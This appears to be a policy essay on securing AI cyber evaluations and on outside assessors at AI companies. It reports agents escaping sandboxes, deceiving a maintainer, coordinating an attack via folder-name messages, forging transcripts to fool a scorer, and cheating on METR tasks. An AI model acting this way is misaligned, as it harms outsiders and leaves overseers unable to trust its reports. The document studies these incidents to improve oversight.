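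Giving a model only some internet access takes work. GitHub hosts many hacking tools, so blocking the whole site would keep out useful software, but allowing it would let the model post there. The tester could copy the tools in advance or use a filter that permits downloads but blocks sign-ins and uploads. The filter would also need protection, since OpenAI's models got online through similar software in the Hugging Face break-in.

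A stored copy of the web would be safer than the live internet. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI now uses such a copy instead of the live internet to train its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes this "offline world" as part of stronger containment for both training and evaluation. A copy cannot include every tool a model might try to use, so a tester may underestimate what an attacker could do with a live connection. For most tests, it is better to risk that error than an attack on a stranger. A tester that specifically needs to measure deception of real people can recruit people who agree to take part.

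Australian government guidance, *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), also favours narrower permissions for tests with reduced safeguards. It recommends using short-lived credentials that operators can revoke and rehearsing emergency shutdowns. It warns testers not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

### Open by design and open by mistake

UK AISI had planned its internet connection, so trying to open a public website would only have confirmed that the connection worked. The same check could have exposed the error at Irregular. At UK AISI, an inspector would have had to ask why the institute wanted the connection and whether more limited access would be enough.

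UK AISI's models also had less reason to treat everyone they found online as simulated. They had a real internet connection for downloading tools, whereas the models at Irregular had been told they were offline. The lack of rules on internet use partly excuses unusual research or downloads, but it does little to excuse inventing people to deceive a maintainer, since the prompt had told the models which networks to attack.

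UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), by 1 October it had tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, with support from the NCSC, and could resume most of its work. The institute now requires a specific reason for allowing internet access. It also promised extra checks that a model can solve each exercise by the intended route.

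A later test shows that such checks are still needed. In December the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, again with their safeguards disabled, had taken control of a hardened simulated network in every completed run. The NCSC had helped review the network's security design. Even so, a router misconfiguration let a model disguise its connections as internal ones and skip part of the intended route, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). This fault made the exercise easier, unlike the faulty prompts in July, which had made some runs harder.

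### Whether the test revealed a danger or created one

UK AISI calls the behaviour in the July incident "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", and says it had never before seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. The simulations support the claim that the test exposed something about the models, because several models from two developers attempted similar attacks. The behaviour therefore did not depend on one unlucky run or one faulty prompt.

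Critics put more of the blame on the tester. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and disabled classifiers. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* argues that the developers were not at fault, because the institute had planned a test with almost no protections. It adds that models trained on reports of professional break-ins will naturally have learned to manipulate people.

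UK AISI used virtual machines to isolate the agents from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out. Willison therefore goes too far when he says the agents had no network sandboxing at all. But the isolation protected only the institute, not the maintainer, who had not agreed to take part. That makes it hard to accept the institute's description of the test as "a controlled evaluation".

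The tester created the danger to outsiders, but the models' willingness to exploit it was a real finding. Anthropic gives the same mixed explanation for this incident and those at Irregular. The finding was partly accidental, because the test was meant to measure hacking skill and a network alarm revealed the deception.

UK AISI has since shown that it can study the same behaviour in simulation without putting anyone at risk, but models may notice the simulation. In 89% of the simulated runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated. Newer Claude models often suspected an alignment test, which may explain some of their better results. Models might behave more naturally with a live connection, but AISI (2026) now says test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

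## New conditions for testers, and models withheld from the UK institute

After the incidents at Irregular and UK AISI, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. By 31 August 2026 it had restarted them and asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic says hacking tests need special care because they reward a model for persisting and finding ways round obstacles. Testers also run them many thousands of times, so even rare misbehaviour is likely to turn up.

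### What Anthropic asks of testers

By default, a hacking test should run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection leads to the model's own API, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. This would have prevented both the accidental internet access at Irregular and the deliberate access at UK AISI. It also rules out connections meant only to supply code packages, like the one OpenAI's models used to reach Hugging Face, so testers must load packages and hacking tools in advance. If they leave out a tool that an attacker would download, the model will look weaker than it is.

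Testers should also keep API keys outside the sandbox, because a model that escaped with a key might send its own requests to the API where the tester couldn't monitor them.

A tester may still have good reason for internet access. For pre-release models, Anthropic says it will work with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its declared scope. Such a review might have caught the problem at UK AISI.

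Before the test, the model itself should look for holes in the sandbox, first by examining the configuration and then by trying to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic wants people to supervise this search closely and run it without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. At Irregular, such a search might have found the less direct routes to the internet.

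This probably takes the most work of these practices, because a rare fault takes many attempts to find. If a model escapes in one run out of 2,000, a tester who makes 300 practice attempts has about a 14% chance of seeing an escape, while an evaluation of 5,000 runs has about a 92% chance of including at least one. The tester's chance should be higher than this if the model in the practice attempts is trying to escape, because it should find a fault more often than one that comes across it by accident. Anthropic still recommends making practice attempts at length, which is hard to fit into the 48 to 72 hours in which Irregular typically delivers its results.

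Testers should also confirm that each exercise is solvable in principle. UK AISI's faulty prompts made some runs look impossible, and Anthropic says agents often look for other ways through when they can't complete a task. The check takes time, but it makes the results more accurate, since a model that fails a broken exercise may still have the skill being tested. This check would not have been enough at Irregular, where two models lost their targets partway through a run. Testers also need to check during the run that the target is still working, and give the model a way to give up.

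Every prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. Anthropic wants the limits phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims that the model has no access. If someone misconfigures the sandbox, an instruction still applies, but a model that believes a false claim may conclude that the real websites it finds are part of the simulation. Adding the instruction takes almost no effort, and the test loses little realism because professional penetration testers also work within an agreed scope. Anthropic's reruns of Opus 4.7 support the change, since a direct instruction stopped the model completely. Mythos 5 was less reliable, so an instruction cannot replace the sandbox.

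Finally, a monitor that has been given the exercise's scope should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise. UK AISI took three days to notice its models' activity, and Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Live monitoring takes more computing power, and false alarms will end some valid runs. Testers also need to see the model's raw reasoning, which many developers hide from customers, so a developer that wants this monitoring has to grant them that additional privilege.

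### Who has to follow them

The practices apply in full to partners that run cyber evaluations with their own harnesses, sandboxes or agents. Anthropic says it follows them internally too. They don't apply to customers who use models such as Claude Fable 5 with the safeguards on.

As of 31 August, the largest gap was that Anthropic was still developing companion practices for partners with access to Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards. These partners use the model mainly for defensive work, but their agents can go beyond their assigned scope, as testers' agents can, and Mythos 5 was behind most of the unsanctioned actions at UK AISI.

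Anthropic asks testers to commit to following the practices but does not describe any inspection to confirm that they do. A tester could commit in good faith and still be mistaken, as Irregular was when it believed its environment was isolated. The practices also set no deadline for telling the developer or the victims about a break-in. This matters because the four developers affected by Irregular's error disclosed it at different times over about seven weeks.

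### What became of the other promises

On 4 August, OpenAI promised its own review. It said that in the following weeks it would examine how it identifies high-risk tests, agrees on their scope and assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, credentials, monitoring, conditions for stopping a test and procedures for reporting incidents. OpenAI planned to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other laboratories to strengthen shared practices.

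OpenAI has since published work on part of this agenda. In October it described stronger containment for its internal training and evaluation. It had tested the containment by having its strongest models attack it, and it reports that they found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. These findings should help anyone who builds a sandbox, but they concern OpenAI's own environments and don't show how the company now decides whether an outside tester may have internet access or a model with fewer safeguards.

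OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also asks governments for stronger safety and security standards across the industry and for public institutions that can evaluate models before release.

Irregular was preparing a white paper on containment and secure cyber evaluations, and OpenAI expected to contribute to it. Irregular does not appear to have published the paper by early December. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, discussed the incidents at a conference on 3 November. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, he said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular had corrected this the same day. Irregular deserves credit for the quick repair, but the first known break-in dates from January, so the company took about six months to discover the error.

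The Australian government's guidance of 12 November, *Securing AI testing environments*, is the closest thing to a public standard. It covers tests with reduced safeguards and tests in which a model can run code or use tools, credentials or networks. It advises organisations to begin by working out how an agent could misuse each of these. The guidance is voluntary and, unlike Anthropic's practices, applies to any developer's models.

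UK AISI wants to work with developers and others on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not seek to impose requirements. For now, a tester that works for several developers may have to meet different conditions for each.

### Whether the conditions favour large testers

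A tester has to spend a lot on a secure sandbox and a live monitor before it can run its first test. Suppose they cost £300,000 a year. A firm that runs 30 evaluations a year would pay £10,000 for each, while a university group that runs two would pay £150,000 for each. These figures are invented, but any fixed cost is higher per evaluation for a tester that runs fewer of them.

UK AISI's experience suggests that improving security takes considerable work. It paused its riskiest tests for about two months while several of its teams worked on security with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and it called this only the first phase. A small nonprofit could not easily spare several teams, and few can get help from a national security agency.

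But large budgets did not prevent the summer's failures. Irregular had raised $80 million, and Bloomberg describes UK AISI as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Even Anthropic checked its recent internal evaluations and found sandbox misconfigurations that its models had used, although no outside system was compromised. A developer that treated a tester's funding as evidence of good containment would have approved both Irregular and UK AISI.

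Some of the conditions also require few resources. A small team can write a clear scope, confirm that an exercise works and disconnect a machine from the internet. A sealed sandbox may take less work than a filter that allows some internet traffic and blocks the rest. AISI has also published a free toolkit for building sandboxes, a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of them and parts of its own evaluation software. Small testers will probably struggle most with live monitoring and long rounds of escape attempts, which need staff and computing power every time.

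The usual reply to the complaint is that a tester who can't contain a model should not receive it. That is right for a hacking test with reduced safeguards, because an escaped model would harm people who never agreed to the test. The tester's small budget does not justify exposing them to that risk.

Small testers could still get access if a developer or a public institute ran the sandbox and let them bring their own exercises. They would give up some independence, because the host could see their questions and might influence the results. For that reason, a public institute would often be a better host than the developer. A specialist who only asks a model questions about biology, with no tools or network access, poses little danger of this kind and shouldn't have to build a hardened cyber range. If developers applied Anthropic's conditions to every outside test, they would exclude useful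 testers and add little safety.

### Which models the UK institute did not get

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI for testing. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to expand access to partners at home and abroad. American bodies similar to UK AISI did receive the model, according to a Financial Times report described in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026).

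On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request with three models the companies had launched on 22 September.

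| Model | Developer and launch | What is known about UK AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic, 1 September | Anthropic did not provide it before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, early September | The institute tested it in the week of its release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic, 22 September | Reportedly covered by the White House request |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI, 22 September | Reportedly covered by the White House request |

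Mythos 5.1 is therefore the only model that Anthropic is firmly known to have withheld. The reports establish that the White House made a request about the models of 22 September, but they are less clear about what each company did. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. Neither company would comment.

The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with industry partners, including Anthropic.

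UK AISI could still test Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of the same underlying model, but Fable's safeguards block some of the work that Mythos 5.1 will do. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, in eWeek, also points out that testing after release comes too late to change the safeguards before launch. Anthropic has changed its defences in response to the institute's earlier findings. It could still do so after a launch, but until then people would be using a version with weaker defences.

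### The American reasons

A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted to ensure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official said the US should go first "because they're American companies" and called this the policy for every new frontier model. On that account, UK AISI had to wait because it was foreign, regardless of its skill or security.

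If a new model can find flaws that nobody has fixed, it makes sense to give American defenders a head start over attackers. Delaying the UK institute's access protects American systems only if the model or the institute's findings might leak, or if Britain might use them against American interests. The official is not reported to have suggested either possibility.

The US government had been preparing its own tests. An executive order of 2 June called for a framework to measure the hacking ability of advanced models before release, and the White House completed it by early August. Developers can choose whether to take part, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). A voluntary framework cannot by itself keep a model from Britain, and the White House only made a request in September. But both companies had seen the government force Anthropic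 to cut off foreign users in June, so they had reason to take the request seriously.

Neither Anthropic's announcement nor the US official gave the July incident at UK AISI as a reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 from the institute. The timing may suggest that it was the cause, since Anthropic withheld the model less than a month after the institute reported what Mythos 5 had done. Anthropic would also have had grounds for caution under its new conditions, because UK AISI did not finish the first phase of its security work until the end of September.

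Most of the evidence suggests a broader American policy. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by 18 July, a week before UK AISI's test began, the administration was already dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The September request also applied to OpenAI, whose model had played only a small part in the incident. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in early September, so OpenAI had not stopped working with the institute. That test is harder to reconcile with a policy covering every new model, unless the US government had already finished its own review of Astra.

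### Where the dispute stands

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request, so American developers could again give UK AISI early access. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives immediately responded to Reuters' questions, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal does not oblige developers to share their models.

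Anthropic and UK AISI were still cooperating later that month. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out on 23 October alongside the institute's report on the July incident. In December UK AISI reported its results for GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards disabled. OpenAI had released the model in November. OpenAI was therefore again trusting the institute with a version of a new model that the public could not get, though the results do not show whether the institute had it before release.

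## METR and assessors embedded in companies

Like UK AISI, METR sees unreleased models only when their developers agree. During 2026 it moved from testing models through an API to working inside the companies that build them, and it published many of the terms it had accepted.

### What OpenAI supplied for GPT-5.6 Sol

For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June 2026, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. It also supplied a guide for outside assessors on setting up the Codex harness, and its updated answers to part of a questionnaire from an earlier METR study.

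METR does not explain what OpenAI removed to make the "railfree" version. The name suggests that some safeguards were missing, which could mean the classifiers, the trained refusals or both. Which ones were missing affects how dangerous METR's access was, because with only its classifiers off, GPT-5.6 Sol still completed almost none of OpenAI's advanced hacking requests.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model's cheating made the measurement unreliable. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted it as success. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

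METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and, even with its privileged access, on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential information, and says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that was based on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

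### How METR protects confidential access

RUSI's taskforce wants developers to assess a tester's own security before access begins. METR's published rules are an example of what such an assessment might examine. In February 2026, METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality, from public information to projects closed to most of its staff. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating the model can generate or read its output. They keep using the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is.

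New METR staff go through background and reference checks and practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. In its policy, METR warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a company's name in a calendar entry that appears on a meeting-room screen. Staff should not confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because a listener could work out by elimination which models it can access. They need a physical security key or similar device and a computer that METR has approved in advance to reach most systems.

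These measures helped METR obtain a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers the design of an organisation's security controls at a single date. A month after METR described them, an attacker stole one of its API keys. A researcher had put an AI-written application on a personal cloud server, and a fault in the program silently switched off its login check. The attacker found the server, asked an AI agent running on it for the key, and used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks, according to METR (2026).

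The key gave access only to public models, because the researcher had no access to anything more sensitive. Least privilege worked here, but the extra traffic went undetected. METR's evaluations normally use so much computing that it did not stand out, and a developer had supplied the credits for free, so there was no unexpected bill.

In May somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it, possibly to get access to advanced models. The hackers used stolen passwords, tried to trick staff and scanned METR's public websites. At about the same time, a fault in METR's public transcript viewer could have exposed unpublished data. METR had meant the viewer's database to hold only material from non-sensitive models, but some output from sensitive ones had got in by mistake. An independent researcher reported the fault. The hackers had probed the same part of the site, but METR found no sign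 that they had discovered the fault or taken anything.

METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public sites from its internal systems and made its credentials expire sooner. It deserves credit for publishing both episodes, which also show why a developer might prefer to keep its model's output on its own computers. METR takes more precautions than many testers could afford and still made these mistakes.

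### What four companies shared for one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents that companies use internally, before or without public release. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. The companies also answered questions about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was progressing.

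METR wanted to know whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust against efforts to find and stop it. METR could not have settled this by testing a public model, because the answer depends on how each company monitors its agents.

The companies could not veto the public report, which was an improvement on METR's earlier agreements. However, until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could have left the pilot without METR announcing it, for example because it expected an embarrassing result.

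METR also acknowledges that its need for good relations with companies affected its judgement. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither "solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant. It stands by the report's conclusions. Its candour makes the report more credible, but readers still cannot see what METR left out.

### METR's review of the Hugging Face break-in

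Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for the first outside review of a summer incident in which AI agents attacked Hugging Face. They found that the attack involved far more than a single escaped model. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

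The agents communicated through the internal repository that supplied their code packages, leaving messages as folder names in its storage. Many had exercises that were unsolvable because the benchmark's makers had made an error. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. But they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by the wrong method, so they looked for ways to deceive it.

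OpenAI had reported that its models took the benchmark's solutions from Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The agents also learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained such forgeries, all on a small scale. A tester who relies on transcripts to reconstruct an incident should therefore compare them with records the model can't alter.

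OpenAI limited the review to the agents' behaviour. Its own investigation, its planned repairs and earlier incidents during training were out of scope, so METR could not judge how well the company had responded. The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, first to clarify how it had assembled the data and then to fill gaps they had pointed out by giving them a fuller set of transcripts. Access to the people who held the data improved the report.

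OpenAI allowed METR to quote thirty passages of raw reasoning, and METR paraphrased others. OpenAI could remove any non-public information and commented on the draft. METR changed some of the emphasis and tone in response, and says it was aware that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in.

METR had agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents at Irregular as well, but it does not appear to have published a report on them. An initial scan of METR's own evaluations found no evidence that agents had attacked outsiders.

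### Anthropic gives METR employee-like access

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to work inside it. They would check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this kind of access on the grounds that the problems behind the Hugging Face attack arose long before release, so a test of the finished model could not have caught them. Apollo had earlier argued for looking inside models that may recognise when they are being tested.

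Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR such access. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, as Boero (2026) also notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require narrow redactions.

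Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators can see that material and give the public their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic wants evaluators to be experts who hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, though its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

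In a high-access assessment that month, METR examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing information that could accelerate other developers.

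That is a legitimate concern, because details of how a company trains models could help a rival reproduce its work. But METR describes a broad right to redact "any non-public information". Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have disagreed with METR. METR was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and to describe in general terms what kinds of evidence were missing. Readers therefore know roughly where they are relying on METR's word without being able to check it.

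### OpenAI's narrower agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise of employee-level access on 12 September. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company announced agreements with four organisations. "Embedded assessor" usually means an outside evaluator with access close to an employee's, but OpenAI uses the term for more limited arrangements. One of the four, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

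| Assessor | What it examines | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, followed by a test of its monitoring | METR sets its priorities within the chosen run; the second assessment has only preliminary agreement |
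| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December, unpaid |

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and reward hacking means earning the reward without doing what the developer intended. Access during training could reveal problems that don't show in the finished model. But each organisation sees only the part of OpenAI that its subject requires, so an assessor looking at one training run may have no way to learn that something worse happened in another.

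The two companies' schemes differ most in scope:

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Employee-like access for risk assessments | An agreed subject and selected material for each assessor |
| Screening | Evaluators should own no shares in Anthropic and not depend on it | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
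| Redaction | No veto, but Anthropic can redact non-public information | OpenAI can redact confidential information, and Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Delay | METR published its October assessment on 5 November | OpenAI can request a delay before publication |

Assessors working inside a company may meet staff and see unpublished research, so screening has to protect more than a single model. OpenAI's right to screen for security and conflicts of interest is reasonable, but each Transluce employee also needs OpenAI's approval before the pilot. A company could use that power to exclude a critic, as developers could when choosing red teamers. OpenAI could reduce this risk by giving Transluce its reasons for any rejection and letting Transluce publish them.

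Conflicts of interest are harder to judge for Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI looks much like contract work. Goodfire may still make the models safer, but a firm that works mainly for OpenAI's researchers gives the public weaker assurance than METR or Apollo does.

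Both schemes include some safeguards on redaction. Apollo Research has the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right that its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI may not redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce will publish which requests for further access OpenAI granted or refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

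The ban on results about internal-only models is more serious. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce could not tell the public if it found that an internal-only model deceived its testers more often than any released one. It would report the finding to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the complete report. The committee could act on the finding, but its members belong to the organisation under assessment.

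Delaying publication is easy to justify when a report describes a fault that criminals could exploit. In its September principles, OpenAI asks assessors to allow time to fix findings before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A finding that training rewarded a model for deception may be of no use to criminals, so there is much less reason to hold it back. The European code of practice normally limits such delays to 30 business days, which would also be a sensible limit for embedded assessors.

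### Who may talk to the assessors

Employees can point an assessor to problems that no document mentions. Apollo's researchers may talk freely only to OpenAI employees on an approved list. If anyone else contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

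Apollo also can't publish what it learns in these conversations unless it can verify it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitor's records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and mistakes, and Apollo's right to disclose a refusal makes it harder to use the rule to hide true information.

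The approved list is harder to defend because an employee who wants to report something managers would prefer to hide must first let the company know about the conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, that no standards for embedded assessment yet exist, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Its frontier assurances lead, Lama Ahmad, said the assessors had deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Even with that access, a nervous employee may still have no private way to speak to them.

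### The three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's employees already had reason to be nervous, because on 9 October the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

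The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

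Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to help an assessor may still send material the company has not agreed to share, and OpenAI cannot protect its secrets if each employee decides alone what outsiders may have. But a company could use a broad confidentiality policy to punish someone for being too helpful. Without seeing the messages and the policy they supposedly breached, an outsider can't tell which happened.

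OpenAI kept working with METR. On 22 October METR reported that one of its employees and a researcher from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new vulnerabilities (listed in METR's *Updates*). METR is also one of the four embedded assessors. This is evidence that OpenAI did not want to exclude METR, but it does little to reassure employees, who have more to lose than METR from a misjudged conversation.

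Korbak later called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Mowshowitz also thinks the agreements fall short of that promise, though he welcomes them as a voluntary step with credible partners. Whatever OpenAI's reasons for the dismissals, it could prevent a similar dispute by telling staff in writing what they may share with assessors and promising not to punish anyone who follows those rules in good faith.

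### Whether embedding reduces leaks

A developer that embeds assessors can keep its files on its own machines. If METR had read the sensitive transcripts only on a developer's computers, the transcripts could not have ended up in METR's database in May. OpenAI will supply Transluce with on-site devices, which should also make it easier to see what the assessors open and to close their accounts on the last day.

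Embedded assessors learn things they could not learn through an API. METR's security rules put a company's training methods, release dates and internal incidents in the most sensitive of four categories, above access to unreleased models. Requiring assessors to use company laptops can't prevent them from disclosing what they remember. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has to keep what one team learns from reaching the other. Its codenames and closed projects are designed to do this. OpenAI's rules include cool-off periods, which can limit how soon an assessor moves to work that creates a conflict.

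Another risk is that an intruder could steal an assessor's account. An account with employee-like access might expose code, documents and several models, whereas a stolen API key for one model lets a thief query that model. Embedding makes leaks from the tester's own computers less likely but could make the theft of one account more damaging. It should reduce the overall risk if the developer gives each assessor access only to the internal systems the work requires, which is easier under OpenAI's narrow scopes than with employee-like access.

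### Whether embedding makes assessors dependent

METR depends less on developers' money than a commercial tester would. It refuses payment for its assessments, and in the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of around $71 million. It does accept free use of models, including credits worth about $400,000 for the Hugging Face review. Free credits for a particular test are a weaker inducement than a fee, but METR would have to find the money elsewhere if developers stopped providing them.

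METR, a nonprofit, depends heavily on AI companies' permission. Only Anthropic can supply its internal records, and METR would lose much of its purpose as an assessor without access to them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot be a real check on the company because it has too few staff, it has close ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

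Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. The comparison fits their daily work, since both read internal records and talk to the people responsible, but it doesn't fit their authority. A bank can't choose its supervisor or remove one after a critical report, and the supervisor's agency can order changes. METR has no such powers, and Gyges is right that its presence is no substitute for regulation.

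He goes further, saying that presenting METR as a check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The published results make that hard to accept. METR found vulnerabilities in both companies' monitoring, and its report on Anthropic's use of AI in research led some people to call for new regulation, according to NPR. In one respect, the public also learns more from METR than from bank supervisors, who normally keep their findings about individual banks confidential.

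Moving into Anthropic's offices did not by itself make METR less free to publish. METR was already concerned about offending companies, and that concern affected the *Frontier Risk Report* at a time when companies could still withdraw without notice. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol from outside in June, OpenAI could block conclusions that rested on confidential information. The embedded team at Anthropic has stronger rights, because the company can redact the team's evidence but cannot veto its report.

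Readers, however, become more dependent on the assessor. Another laboratory that doubts METR's results on the released GPT-5.6 Sol can run its own tests, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat an assessment based on internal records that the company has redacted. Deeper access is likely to mean that more of the evidence is secret, so it matters more whether the assessor was free to offend the company.

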